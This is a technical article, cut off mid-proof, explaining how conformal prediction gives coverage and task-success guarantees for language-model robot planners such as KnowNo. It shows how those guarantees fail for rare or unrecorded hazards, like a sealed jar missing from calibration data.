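# Conformal coverage guarantees for robot planners and hazards missing from the calibration data

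## How a calibration set yields a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The user chooses an error level, say 10%, and the method returns sets that contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. It requires only test cases with known answers, not a theory of how the model reaches its answers, which makes it attractive for large neural networks, where such a theory rarely exists.

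Robot planning, which means deciding what a robot should do next, is one of the newer uses of conformal prediction. A planner built on a language model will sometimes choose a wrong action with great confidence, which in a kitchen can start a fire. With conformal prediction, the planner produces a set of candidate actions. The robot acts alone if the set contains one action and asks a person if it contains several. The guarantee limits how often the correct action will be missing from the set. However, this limit is calculated from labelled example situations, which can't include everything that can go wrong in a kitchen. How far the guarantee covers a hazard missing from the examples depends on the details of its derivation, which is short enough to give in full.

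### The planner and its data

A scenario is one complete situation that a planner faces, consisting of the environment, the instruction, and the goal the person has in mind. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the planner KnowNo, gives an example. A person asks the robot to place the bowl in the microwave while two bowls, one plastic and one metal, stand on the counter. The person means the plastic bowl but does not say so, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

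The planner's model receives a description of the scenario and a short list of candidate actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. It gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. These confidences can be badly off. For example, a model may give 0.9 to actions that are right half the time. The argument below does not require the confidences to be accurate. For simplicity, we assume that exactly one candidate is correct.

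The calibration set is N scenarios, kept apart from the model's training data, in which a person has marked the correct action. For each scenario, the planner's developers compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A confidence of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2, and 0.05 gives 0.95, so a high score means the model had little confidence in the correct action. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds for any score function, but they call the choice of score the most important practical decision in the method, because a poor score produces large, uninformative sets.

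### Setting the threshold

Robot planners use a version of the method called split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The name refers to the split between the data used to build the model and the data used to calibrate it. The user chooses an error level ε, and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct action in each of the N calibration scenarios.
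2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. In a new scenario, compute 1 minus the confidence for every candidate action, and put into the prediction set every candidate for which the result is at most q.

With 19 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.1, (N+1)(1−ε) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, or the second largest. If that score is 0.62, the planner includes every action in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the model then assigns 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and 0.09 to everything else combined in a new scene, the set includes both bowls and the robot asks which one the person means. If the model had assigned 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the set would have contained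 only that action.

The "+1" in the third step accounts for the new scenario, and it matters when N is small. With 20 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.1, the formula gives k = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. As the proof below shows, using the 19th smallest score as the threshold covers the correct action with probability 19/21, or about 90.5%. Without the "+1", k would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, and coverage would be 18/21, or about 86%.

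The same formula determines the minimum size of the calibration set. If k is larger than N, there is no k-th smallest score, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity. Every candidate then enters the prediction set, and the robot always asks for help. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration scenarios for an error level of 10% and at least 99 for 1%.

### The rank argument

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct action. The claim is that coverage is at least 1−ε. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove this in a few lines in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Their proof uses a quantile lemma and requires only counting and one assumption.

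S₁ to S_N are the calibration scores, and S_new is the score of the correct action in the new scenario. The planner cannot compute S_new because it does not know which action is correct, but the proof only requires that S_new exists. The fourth step of the procedure implies that the prediction set contains the correct action exactly when S_new ≤ q.

The first step of the proof is to show that S_new is at most the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores exactly when it is at most the k-th smallest of all N+1 scores, including S_new itself. Adding a number to a list can never raise the k-th smallest entry, so if S_new is at most the k-th smallest entry of the longer list, it is also at most the k-th smallest entry of the shorter one. Conversely, if S_new is above the k-th smallest entry of the longer list, removing S_new leaves that entry where it was, so S_new is above the k-th smallest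 entry of the shorter list too.

So the correct action is in the set exactly when S_new is among the k smallest of the N+1 scores. With 19 calibration scenarios and k = 18, the set contains the correct action if S_new ranks 18th or lower among the 20 scores, counting from the smallest.

Only this step uses the assumption that the calibration scenarios and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. If they are, their scores are exchangeable too, and S_new is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. Eighteen of those ranks give coverage, so the probability of coverage is 18/20 = 0.9. In general, if no scores are tied, the probability is k/(N+1). By the definition of k in the third step, this is at least the target of 1−ε and at most 1/(N+1) above it. Ties can only increase the coverage.

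The rest of the argument holds for any list of numbers, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is, what its confidences mean, or how difficult the scenarios are. If a model often assigns almost no confidence to the correct action, the calibration scores and therefore the threshold are high, so the planner includes nearly every candidate in its sets. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets are too large to be useful. A good model gives small sets at the same coverage.

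Because the proof does not depend on the model's quality, a better model cannot restore the guarantee when the assumption fails. A capable model may still choose the right action in a scenario unlike any in the calibration set, and often will, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Exchangeable scenarios give exchangeable scores only if the same fixed function computes all of them, so the developers must fix the model, its prompt and the score function before they look at the calibration results. Suppose a team compares two prompts, keeps the one with fewer errors on the calibration set, and then computes the threshold from the same scenarios. Because the team picked the prompt to suit the 19 calibration scenarios, the new scenario's score will tend to rank higher than it would by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues give readers a similar case, with two models instead of two prompts, as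 an exercise in how the guarantee fails.

### What exchangeability asks for

The usual way to obtain exchangeable scenarios is to draw them independently from a single distribution. Calibration scenarios come from the calibration distribution, P, and scenarios in actual use come from the deployment distribution, Q. When all the draws are independent and Q is the same as P, the order of the scenarios carries no information and the rank argument applies. Any difference between Q and P, known as distribution shift, makes these independent draws no longer exchangeable.

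Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. If 20 kitchen scenes are written on cards and shuffled, with the first 19 used for calibration and the last for testing, the draws are strongly dependent, since anyone who knows the pack and has seen 19 cards can name the twentieth. But every order of the pack is equally likely, so the planner still covers the last scene with probability 18/20. Angelopoulos and colleagues also mention Pólya's urn, a textbook model in which each marble drawn goes back into the urn with extra marbles of the same colour. Early draws heavily influence later ones, but any sequence of colours is exactly as likely as the same colours in another order.

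The coverage guarantee requires more than each scenario having the same distribution individually. Suppose the calibration set has two scenarios, the second a duplicate of the first because the camera filmed the same counter twice, and the new scenario is drawn independently from the same process. All three have the same distribution. With ε = 1/3, the formula gives k = 2, so the threshold is the larger of the two calibration scores and the target coverage is two thirds. But the two calibration scores are equal, so the new score is compared with only one distinct value and (ties aside) falls below it only half the time. Near-duplicates in a real calibration set cause a similar but smaller loss of coverage.

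Exchangeability depends on the process that produced the scenarios, so a developer cannot establish it by examining one new scene and finding that it looks ordinary. A strange-looking scene does not refute it either, since the same process can produce strange scenes rarely. Statisticians can weaken the assumption, for example with the likelihood-ratio weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, but each method requires some other assumption about how P and Q are related.

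### What the probability averages over

The 90% in the example is an average over the random draws of both the 19 calibration scenarios and the new scenario. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. As Ren and colleagues point out, it strictly applies to someone who collects a fresh calibration set for every new scenario. A real robot uses the threshold from a single calibration set for months.

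The threshold q determines the long-run coverage, which is the share of scenarios from P in which the correct action scores at most q. If the calibration set happens by chance to contain too many easy scenes, the threshold will be too low, and the robot will miss the correct action more often than the user agreed to.

How unlucky can it get? If the scenarios are independent draws from P, the answer is exact. Replace each score by its percentile in the full distribution of scores that P produces. For independent draws without ties, these percentiles scatter evenly between 0 and 1, and the long-run coverage is simply the percentile of the threshold. The coverage therefore behaves like the k-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. That quantity follows a well-known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k and N+1−k. (With ties, the coverage tends to be higher still.)

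For 19 scenarios and ε = 0.1, the beta distribution of coverage has parameters 18 and 2. Average coverage is the intended 90%, but the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and roughly one in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With N = 400, which Ren and colleagues call modest, k is 361 and the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. Even then, about one calibration set in a hundred gives long-run coverage below 86%.

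A user who wants 90% from the one calibration set at hand can buy it with a stricter threshold. The user first picks a small probability δ of drawing a misleading calibration set, and then runs the procedure at a working error level ε̂ below the ε that the user actually wants. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the long-run coverage is then at least

Beta⁻¹(δ; N+1−v, v), where v = ⌊(N+1)ε̂⌋.

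Here Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta-distributed variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability δ, and the lower half-brackets mean rounding down. The user lowers ε̂ until this bound reaches 1−ε. Ren and colleagues do this with N = 400 and δ = 0.01. For a target of 90%, the calculation stops at v = 27, which corresponds to a working error level of about 6.7%. The threshold becomes the 374th smallest score instead of the 361st, and average coverage rises to a little over 93%. The extra three points give the user 99% confidence that coverage with this particular calibration set is at least 90%, but they also lead to larger prediction sets and more requests for help.

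| | Marginal guarantee | Guarantee for one calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| What the probability averages over | The calibration set and the new scenario | The new scenario only |
| Assumption | Exchangeability | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Threshold for N = 400, target 90% | 361st smallest score | 374th smallest score, for 99% confidence |
| Average coverage | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The stronger guarantee needs the stronger assumption in the second row, as the pack of cards shows. Before the shuffle, the chance of covering the last card is 18/20. Once 19 cards are on the table, the last one is determined, and the chance is either 1 or 0. Exchangeability alone allows this, but independence rules it out because the calibration scenarios then carry no information about the next draw beyond what they reveal about P. Vovk (2012) had already found, in *Conditional validity of inductive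 conformal predictors*, whose title uses an older name for the split method, that the method achieves this kind of validity automatically. He had to modify it for the other kinds he examined, such as validity for each type of input or for each correct answer.

Those other kinds matter for safety because both guarantees in the table are averages over scenarios, so the permitted 10% of errors can all fall on the same kind of task. If one scenario in ten involves heating something, a planner that never covers the correct action in those scenarios but always covers it in the rest has a coverage of exactly 90%, which is consistent with every theorem stated so far.

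### A jar that the calibration set lacks

Ren and colleagues built their kitchen scenarios from a list of 18 objects, including bottled and canned drinks, bags of chips, fruit, sponges, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. The kitchen also has a microwave and a portable stove. A calibration set of such scenes includes many cases where metal could end up in the microwave, but none with a sealed jar. Suppose a user asks the robot to warm up soup that is in a glass jar with the lid screwed tight. The robot should take the lid off first, because trapped steam can burst the jar.

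That last sentence can be true for different reasons, and they need separate names.

The jar may be an unsampled hazard, meaning one that the distribution P can produce but that did not appear in the N scenarios drawn. The team collected its scenarios from ordinary homes, some of which keep soup in sealed jars, so a jar could well have turned up. If the team kept collecting scenarios the same way, it would eventually find one.

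The sealed jar may be an unsupported hazard, meaning that it lies outside the support of P, the set of scenarios that P can produce. The kitchen list above is a clear case, since a program that draws objects from 18 fixed items will never place a jar on the counter. A team can create the same gap without a list by visiting only homes unlike the one where the robot will work.

The hazard may also be unrecorded, meaning that the jar stood on the counter in some of the calibration scenes but the data do not show it. The object detector may have written "soup" into the text that the model receives, without mentioning glass or a lid. Or the detector may have described the jar correctly, but the person who labelled the scene overlooked the lid and marked "put the jar in the microwave" as correct. Ren and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own system, whose guarantee assumes that the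 text input fully represents the objects in the environment.

In all three cases, a developer who searches the calibration set for sealed jars will find none. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to know how the team collected, described and labelled its scenarios. The distinction matters because the coverage guarantee has different consequences in each case.

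## How language-model robot planners turn coverage into a task success guarantee

Coverage is a property of a set of candidate actions, but a user wants to know how often the robot will finish its task. KnowNo, a planner by Ren and colleagues, connects the two by having a person answer the robot's questions. Later planners in this line of work keep most of its structure and assumptions.

KnowNo built on earlier language-model planners. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), SayCan combined a language model's scores with a learned estimate of what the robot could do in its current surroundings, and Inner Monologue added feedback from the environment. Neither let the user choose a failure rate and have the robot ask for help just often enough to meet it.

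### Five options and a question

KnowNo's language model receives a prompt that lists the objects in view, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenarios. It then writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. The planner asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter. The conformal procedure uses these five probabilities as confidences.

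The letters keep an option's length from affecting its score. A language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities for its parts, so long sentences score lower than short ones regardless of meaning. Ren and colleagues also tested calibration on whole-sentence probabilities. In tasks with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length, this increased the average prediction set from 2.17 options to 4.06, and the robot asked for help in every trial instead of 79% of them.

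The theorem requires a correct answer among the candidates. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures there is one even when the model's four proposals are all wrong. Suppose a person asks for warm soup, the soup is in a sealed jar, and none of the four proposals involves taking off the lid. The correct answer is then the letter for the fifth option.

However, the fifth option, "an option not listed here", has to pass the same threshold as the others. A model that assigns high confidence to putting the sealed jar in the microwave will usually leave too little for the fifth option to stay in the set. The planner can therefore signal that its list is incomplete only when the model already assigns enough confidence to that option.

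### From coverage to task completion

When KnowNo asks for help, it shows the person the whole prediction set. The person picks the correct action, supplies the missing action if the correct answer is the fifth option, or halts the robot if nothing in the set is correct.

For a task with one step, this leaves three cases:

- The set contains only the correct action, and the robot performs it.
- The set contains the correct action and others, and the person picks the correct one.
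- The set lacks the correct action, and the task fails.

Coverage limits the probability of the last case to ε, so the robot completes at least 1−ε of its tasks. Ren and colleagues state the stronger form of this result, which applies to one calibration set.

The failures can differ greatly in harm. If the set contains two wrong actions, the person halts the robot and the task is delayed. If it contains one wrong action, the robot performs it without anyone checking. The theorem limits only the total rate of these failures, so a 15% error level allows 15% of tasks to end in harmless halts or 15% to end in unsupervised mistakes.

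Many instructions allow more than one good action. For example, a person who asks for a soda might accept either a Coke or a Sprite. During calibration, Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable action with the highest model confidence as the correct one. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable action.

A set can contain only one action even when the instruction is ambiguous. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo's set included only the action of using the top drawer. The person meant the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success, but the set would have missed the correct action if the person had meant the other one. Ren and colleagues attribute the confident choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

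### Tasks with several steps

A robot sorting three objects makes several decisions, and what it sees at the second depends on what it did at the first. Because the steps are not independent, a threshold calibrated with each step as a separate data point would have no proven coverage guarantee. Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole task as one data point.

To build the calibration set, the team works through each scenario with the correct actions and records the model's confidence in the correct action at every step. The confidence of the sequence is the lowest of these values:

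f(sequence) = min over steps t of f(correct action at step t).

The nonconformity score of a sequence is 1 minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any of the correct actions. If the model gave the correct actions confidences of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.45, the sequence has a confidence of 0.45 and a score of 0.55. The developers then compute the threshold q from the N sequence scores as before.

The result is a prediction set of complete action sequences, which the robot can build one step at a time because a sequence's confidence is the lowest of its step confidences. That minimum is at least 1−q exactly when every step's confidence is at least 1−q, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step, using only what it has seen so far. The correct sequence belongs to the sequence-level set exactly when each step's set contains the correct action. An average would not have worked, because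 high confidence in later steps could make up for low confidence earlier, and the robot would have to know those later values in advance.

The robot's actions also change what it sees next, which is a problem because the calibration sequences record only what follows correct actions. But as long as every prediction set so far has contained the correct action, the robot has taken that action, alone or with help, so its next view is one that correct actions would have produced. Once a set misses the correct action, the robot may end up in a situation unlike any in the calibration data, but by then the task already counts as failed.

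Because of this step in the proof, the theorem guarantees nothing about what a robot decides after a mistake. For example, a robot that has wrongly put the sealed jar in the microwave may then have to decide whether to switch the microwave on, and that decision may be the last chance to prevent damage.

Longer tasks also need more help because the model has more chances to be unsure at some step, which tends to lower the minimum confidence across steps and raise the threshold. A common alternative to sequence-level calibration is to calibrate each step separately and add up the permitted errors, but this is often too cautious. It would require 95% coverage at each of three steps to promise 85% overall.

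### What KnowNo's experiments measured

The simulated tests used a robot arm, three coloured blocks and three coloured bowls. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous by renaming objects, using vague numbers, or leaving directions open ("next to the green bowl"). Each calibration set had 400 scenarios, and they ran 200 trials of each method in each of the three settings, with a target of 85%.

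KnowNo stayed closest to the target success rate overall. One competing method added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a chosen level. This works only if the confidences are accurate, and the method did not reach the target consistently. With an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of the trials with renamed objects and 69% of those with open directions.

Two of the tests with real robots let us compare choosing the right plan with completing the task. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the model's prompt. This was the multi-step test, with 50 trials and a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%.

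| Test | Target | Correct plan | Completed task | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, robot never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, robot never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The food-sorting result is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it. With 50 trials, a measured success rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 87%. The benefit of asking is much clearer, since the robot that never asked completed about half as many tasks.

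The kitchen test's scenarios came from seven equally likely types of instruction. One type, "unsafe", included the instruction about the two bowls, and on average about 57 of the 400 calibration scenarios would be of this type. The researchers had therefore anticipated the hazard of the metal bowl and included it in the distribution.

Even for this known hazard, the overall success rate proves little, because the permitted errors can all fall on one type of task. The "unsafe" type is one of seven, or 14.3% of scenarios, so a planner that missed every "unsafe" scenario and no other would have 85.7% coverage and meet the target.

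Ren and colleagues sampled their test scenarios from the same constructed distributions as the calibration data, using a program that picked objects, goals and instructions at random from fixed lists. They also adapted some scenarios to the hardware. Their object detector often confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty, so they changed the distribution to keep these items apart. They put clear tape on the doughnut and the waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them. These are sensible choices for testing a planner, and the results confirm the theorem where its assumption holds, but they don't measure what happens when a home contains something that isn't on the lists.

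A further test replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was strongly biased towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still met its 85% target, choosing correct plans in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it had to ask for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% with the original model. This fits the rank argument, which does not depend on the model's quality.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

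Turning coverage into a task success guarantee depends on four assumptions about the world, and developers must also finalize the model and prompt before calibration.

| Assumption | What it does in the argument | How KnowNo's experiments met it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and new scenarios come from one distribution | Makes every rank of the new score equally likely | The same program generated both |
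| The text input describes all relevant objects | Ensures that the right answer for the text is also right in the room | Few object types, or scenarios chosen to suit the detector |
| The robot can execute the chosen action | Turns a correct plan into a completed task | Nearly always true in food sorting, true for about 86% of kitchen actions |
| The person helps faithfully | Turns a set containing the correct action into the correct action | The researchers assumed it |

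The kitchen test shows how far task success can fall short when the third assumption fails. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, so the conformal part met the promised 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

Faithful help requires attention as well as honesty. If the robot offers a choice between heating the sealed jar and asking for something else, the person has to notice the lid. A user who picks the jar in a hurry, or who answers without looking, violates the assumption that help is faithful.

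Ren and colleagues suggest that a future robot could collect its calibration data in the home where it will work, with the user stating the true goal each time. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. Such data would match deployment much better than a list of 18 objects written in advance, as long as the home and the way it is used stay the same.

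### Introspective planning: fewer questions from better reasoning

A robot that asks for help in two thirds of its kitchen tasks saves its user little work. Much of the later research therefore tries to get smaller prediction sets at the same coverage. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) first gives a model 400 tasks with their valid options and has it explain in writing why those options are valid. For a new task, the planner adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model reasons about the task, and the planner then applies conformal prediction to the model's confidences, as in KnowNo.

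Retrieval changes the scores, but the coverage proof still holds as long as the stored examples come from outside the calibration set. Otherwise, the planner could retrieve the answer to a calibration scenario while that scenario is being scored. The score would then be unusually low, and the threshold would be too low for new scenarios.

Liang and colleagues extended the kitchen tasks with an oven, a deep fryer, a grill and cookware of many materials. They used 400 scenarios for calibration and 200 for testing, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model and a target of 85%. They also tested a "direct" version, in which the model lists the options it classifies as valid, with no calibration step and no guarantee.

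| Share of cases | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Robot asks although the task is unambiguous (share of unambiguous tasks) | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Set contains an unsafe option | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Robot is certain of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

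Better reasoning removed most of the needless questions, as intended, but the version without a guarantee did best on nearly every measure. A user who expects tasks like these 200 might reasonably prefer it. The calibrated versions add a limit that does not depend on good reasoning. The counts in the last row are two, three and one tasks out of 200, which are too small to rank the methods.

Liang and colleagues also tested KnowNo on scenarios that differed from the calibration mix. On 100 scenes with unseen objects and instructions, its sets contained the correct action in 80% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. The target was again 85%, and with 100 scenes a five-point shortfall could easily be chance, so these figures don't show whether the new objects reduced coverage. They also come from one collection of scenes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same coverage on another.

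In a test restricted to safety-critical scenarios, KnowNo with GPT-4 had the correct action in 83% of its sets, close to the target, but 64% of the sets contained an unsafe option. Coverage permits this because a set with both the plastic and the metal bowl counts as a success if the plastic one is correct, and the person is expected to choose it. So in most of these scenarios, safety depended on the person's answer. The hazards were familiar ones, such as metal in the microwave, which the researchers had deliberately included in their data. Liang and colleagues caution that their method cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty and could lead to behaviour that is not safe enough in safety-critical systems.

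### CoFineLLM and its out-of-distribution test

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of questions by training the model itself. Ordinary training rewards confidence in the correct action. They add a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains the correct action and at least one other:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty,

penalty = max(0, p_rival − (1−q)) if p_correct ≥ 1−q, and 0 otherwise.

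Here p_correct is the model's confidence in the correct action, p_rival is its highest confidence in any wrong one, and λ is the penalty's weight. When the correct action is missing from the set, the penalty is zero and the ordinary loss trains the model to include it. Because the right cut-off changes as the model learns, the training procedure recomputes q every ten epochs. After training, the developers calibrate the model in the usual way, on fresh scenarios.

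Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma3-1B, on 4,000 tasks in a simulated grid world, with 400 more for calibration and 400 for evaluation. Each task was to go to an object, pick up an object, pick up one object and then go to another, or place one object next to another. With a coverage target of 95%, ordinary training led to requests for help at 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM reduced this to 9.7%. Both methods reached 98.7% coverage.

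They then kept the threshold from these grids and tested the planner on 80 scenarios from a different distribution. The original grids measured 8×8 cells including the walls and contained keys, balls, boxes and doors. The new ones measured 3×5 and contained traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The four types of task stayed the same. Coverage was 98.1% for CoFineLLM and 95.1% for the ordinarily trained model, so both stayed above the 95% target.

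This is encouraging evidence about new objects and rooms, but it is weaker than it looks. The new scenarios were probably easier for the planner, which needed help on 6% of steps in the new grids, down from 9.7% in the old ones, and completed 72% of missions without any help, up from 50%. Both models also started with coverage nearly four percentage points above the target, and the ordinarily trained one lost almost all of that margin. The sample is small too, and even one miss in 80 scenarios is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%, above the permitted 5%.

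None of the 80 scenarios contained a new hazard. The hydrants and cars were objects to approach or carry, like the keys and balls before them, and the missions involved no heat, pressure or fragile material. In the hardware demonstrations, a small wheeled robot with an arm carried out the planner's plans in a miniature street scene. The test therefore shows that coverage can hold when the objects and layout change but the tasks keep the same form. It gives no evidence about cases where a jar makes an otherwise normal action dangerous.

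### Planners of 2026

The most recent planners relax some of KnowNo's assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that the robot can execute whatever it chooses, which failed in the kitchen. The robot generates ten possible movement sequences, and a learned simulator called a world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, describes the predicted outcomes in words and assigns a confidence that each matches the instruction. The list again ends with a "none of the above" option.

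If the prediction set contains one movement sequence, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues then recalibrate, because learning changes the distribution of the robot's movements and the old scores no longer match it.

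They also define the score more strictly than KnowNo does when several actions are acceptable. The score uses the model's lowest confidence in any correct option at any step, so the guarantee concerns whether the sets include every correct option. A set with only the top drawer would count as a miss if the instruction allowed either drawer.

The tests covered one simulated and two real manipulation tasks, with 80 calibration examples, 40 test samples from the same distribution and a target of 85%. The proposed method reached the target, although with 40 samples the measured rate has a standard error of more than five points. The guarantee now also assumes that the descriptions faithfully represent what the movements would do. For the real tasks, the world model was trained on 350 recorded attempts at placing a cup or inserting a block. The conformal step cannot establish whether such a model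 would predict that a heated jar bursts, because that depends on the model's training.

The system in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates an instruction into a formal specification, a logical formula that a robot's planning software can check and follow, and then either accepts or withholds the translation. The calibration limits the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula, and a withheld formula never counts as an error. For hazards, this is arguably a more useful measure than KnowNo's completion rate, which doesn't distinguish a halt from an unsupervised mistake.

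The calibration rule is again a matter of counting. With n calibration examples, the system picks the most permissive threshold for which

(number of wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 examples and ε = 5%, the system may accept at most four wrong translations in the calibration set. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system withholds every translation. Like KnowNo's proof, this one requires the calibration examples and the new instruction to be exchangeable. A translation counts as wrong if it differs from the reference formula that a person or benchmark supplied. If that formula ignores the lid of the jar, a dangerous translation would count as correct.

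Because exchangeability may fail, the system also screens each instruction before translating it and defers those that look unlike the calibration examples. The screen uses only the instruction's wording, so a request to warm up the soup would pass as an ordinary kitchen task whether the soup is in an open bowl or a sealed jar.

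## Hazards that were possible during calibration but never drawn

Suppose a team collects 400 calibration scenarios in homes that sometimes keep soup in sealed jars, and by chance none of the scenarios includes a sealed jar. The jar is then an unsampled hazard. The team deploys the robot in homes of the same kind, so exchangeability holds.

The coverage guarantee therefore still holds, even though no calibration scenario contained a sealed jar. The rank argument requires only that all the scenarios come from the same process, so the new scenario doesn't have to resemble any calibration scenario. A kitchen with a sealed jar is one of the possible draws that the guarantee averages over.

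### What the average allows

The jar counts for very little in that average. If a hazard occurs in a share h of scenarios, then

overall coverage = (1 − h) × coverage elsewhere + h × coverage on the hazard.

A planner can meet its coverage target even if its prediction set never contains the correct action when a particular hazard is present. For example, if the target is 85%, a hazard such as a sealed jar appears in 0.5% of scenarios, and the planner has 85.5% coverage in all other scenarios, its overall coverage is 0.995 × 0.855 + 0.005 × 0, or about 85.1%.

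In the worst case, all the permitted errors fall on the hazard, so the guarantee only limits the miss rate there to ε/h, where h is the hazard's share of scenarios. With ε = 0.15, a kind of task that makes up 30% of scenarios can have a miss rate of up to 50%. For anything that makes up 15% of scenarios or less, ε/h is at least 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, extends this reasoning to all inputs at once. For any share r, at least 1 − r of the inputs have coverage of at least 1 − ε/r. Colombo also derives a bound that can be tighter when coverage varies little from input to input:

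1 − ε − √(V(1 − r)/r),

where V is the variance of coverage across inputs. In tests on four datasets with ε = 0.05, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. With V = 0.01, this bound is above zero only when r is more than about 1.1%, so a hazard in 0.5% of scenarios is still out of reach. Colombo's experiments also estimate V from the coverage of similar examples, and the examples most similar to an unseen jar are probably open bowls that the planner handles well.

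### How easily a sample misses a hazard

If the scenarios are independent draws, N of them all lack the hazard with probability (1 − h)^N.

| Share of scenarios with the hazard | Chance that 400 scenarios contain none | Scenarios needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 13.5% | 598 |
| 0.25% | 36.7% | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 67.0% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if jars occurred in 0.75% of scenarios, 400 draws would include at least one about 95% of the time. A calibration set of 400 scenarios without jars therefore shows only, at 95% confidence, that jars occur in less than about 0.75% of scenarios. A robot that does ten tasks a day could still encounter one every two weeks.

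That bound applies to a single hazard that the developer thought to look for. Homes contain many rare hazards, and a sample that catches most of the common ones will still miss many of the others. If there are 40 kinds of hazard and each occurs in 0.25% of scenarios, a calibration set of 400 scenarios misses about 15 kinds on average. Together, those 15 kinds account for almost 4% of the scenarios the robot will face.

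Drawing the hazard during calibration would have a limited effect on the threshold. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, which leaves 59 scores above it. A hazard present in 0.5% of scenarios appears twice on average in 400. If the model gives the correct action almost no confidence both times, those two scores take two of the 59 places, and the threshold rises by at most two ranks. The main benefit of drawing the hazard is that a person reading through the data may notice it and act on it.

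### Why no method can promise coverage in every scenario

A user would rather have 85% coverage in each scenario separately, including the one with the jar. Statisticians call this conditional coverage.

Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about P, adapting a result by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. The theorem concerns inputs so varied that each exact input has zero probability, which is roughly true of camera images. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof, applied below to a planner with 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%.

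1. Choose any image, such as one particular view of a sealed jar, and any candidate action, whether sensible or not.
2. Imagine a second world where scenarios come from P, except that one time in a million this exact image appears and the chosen action is correct.
3. A method that promises 85% coverage for every input and every distribution must keep that promise in the second world. When it receives this image there, its set must contain the chosen action at least 85% of the time.
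4. However, 400 scenarios from the second world include the image with a probability of at most 0.04%. Otherwise they are indistinguishable from 400 scenarios drawn from P, so under P too the set must contain the chosen action at least 84.96% of the time.
5. Replacing one in a million with ever smaller numbers brings this figure to 85%.

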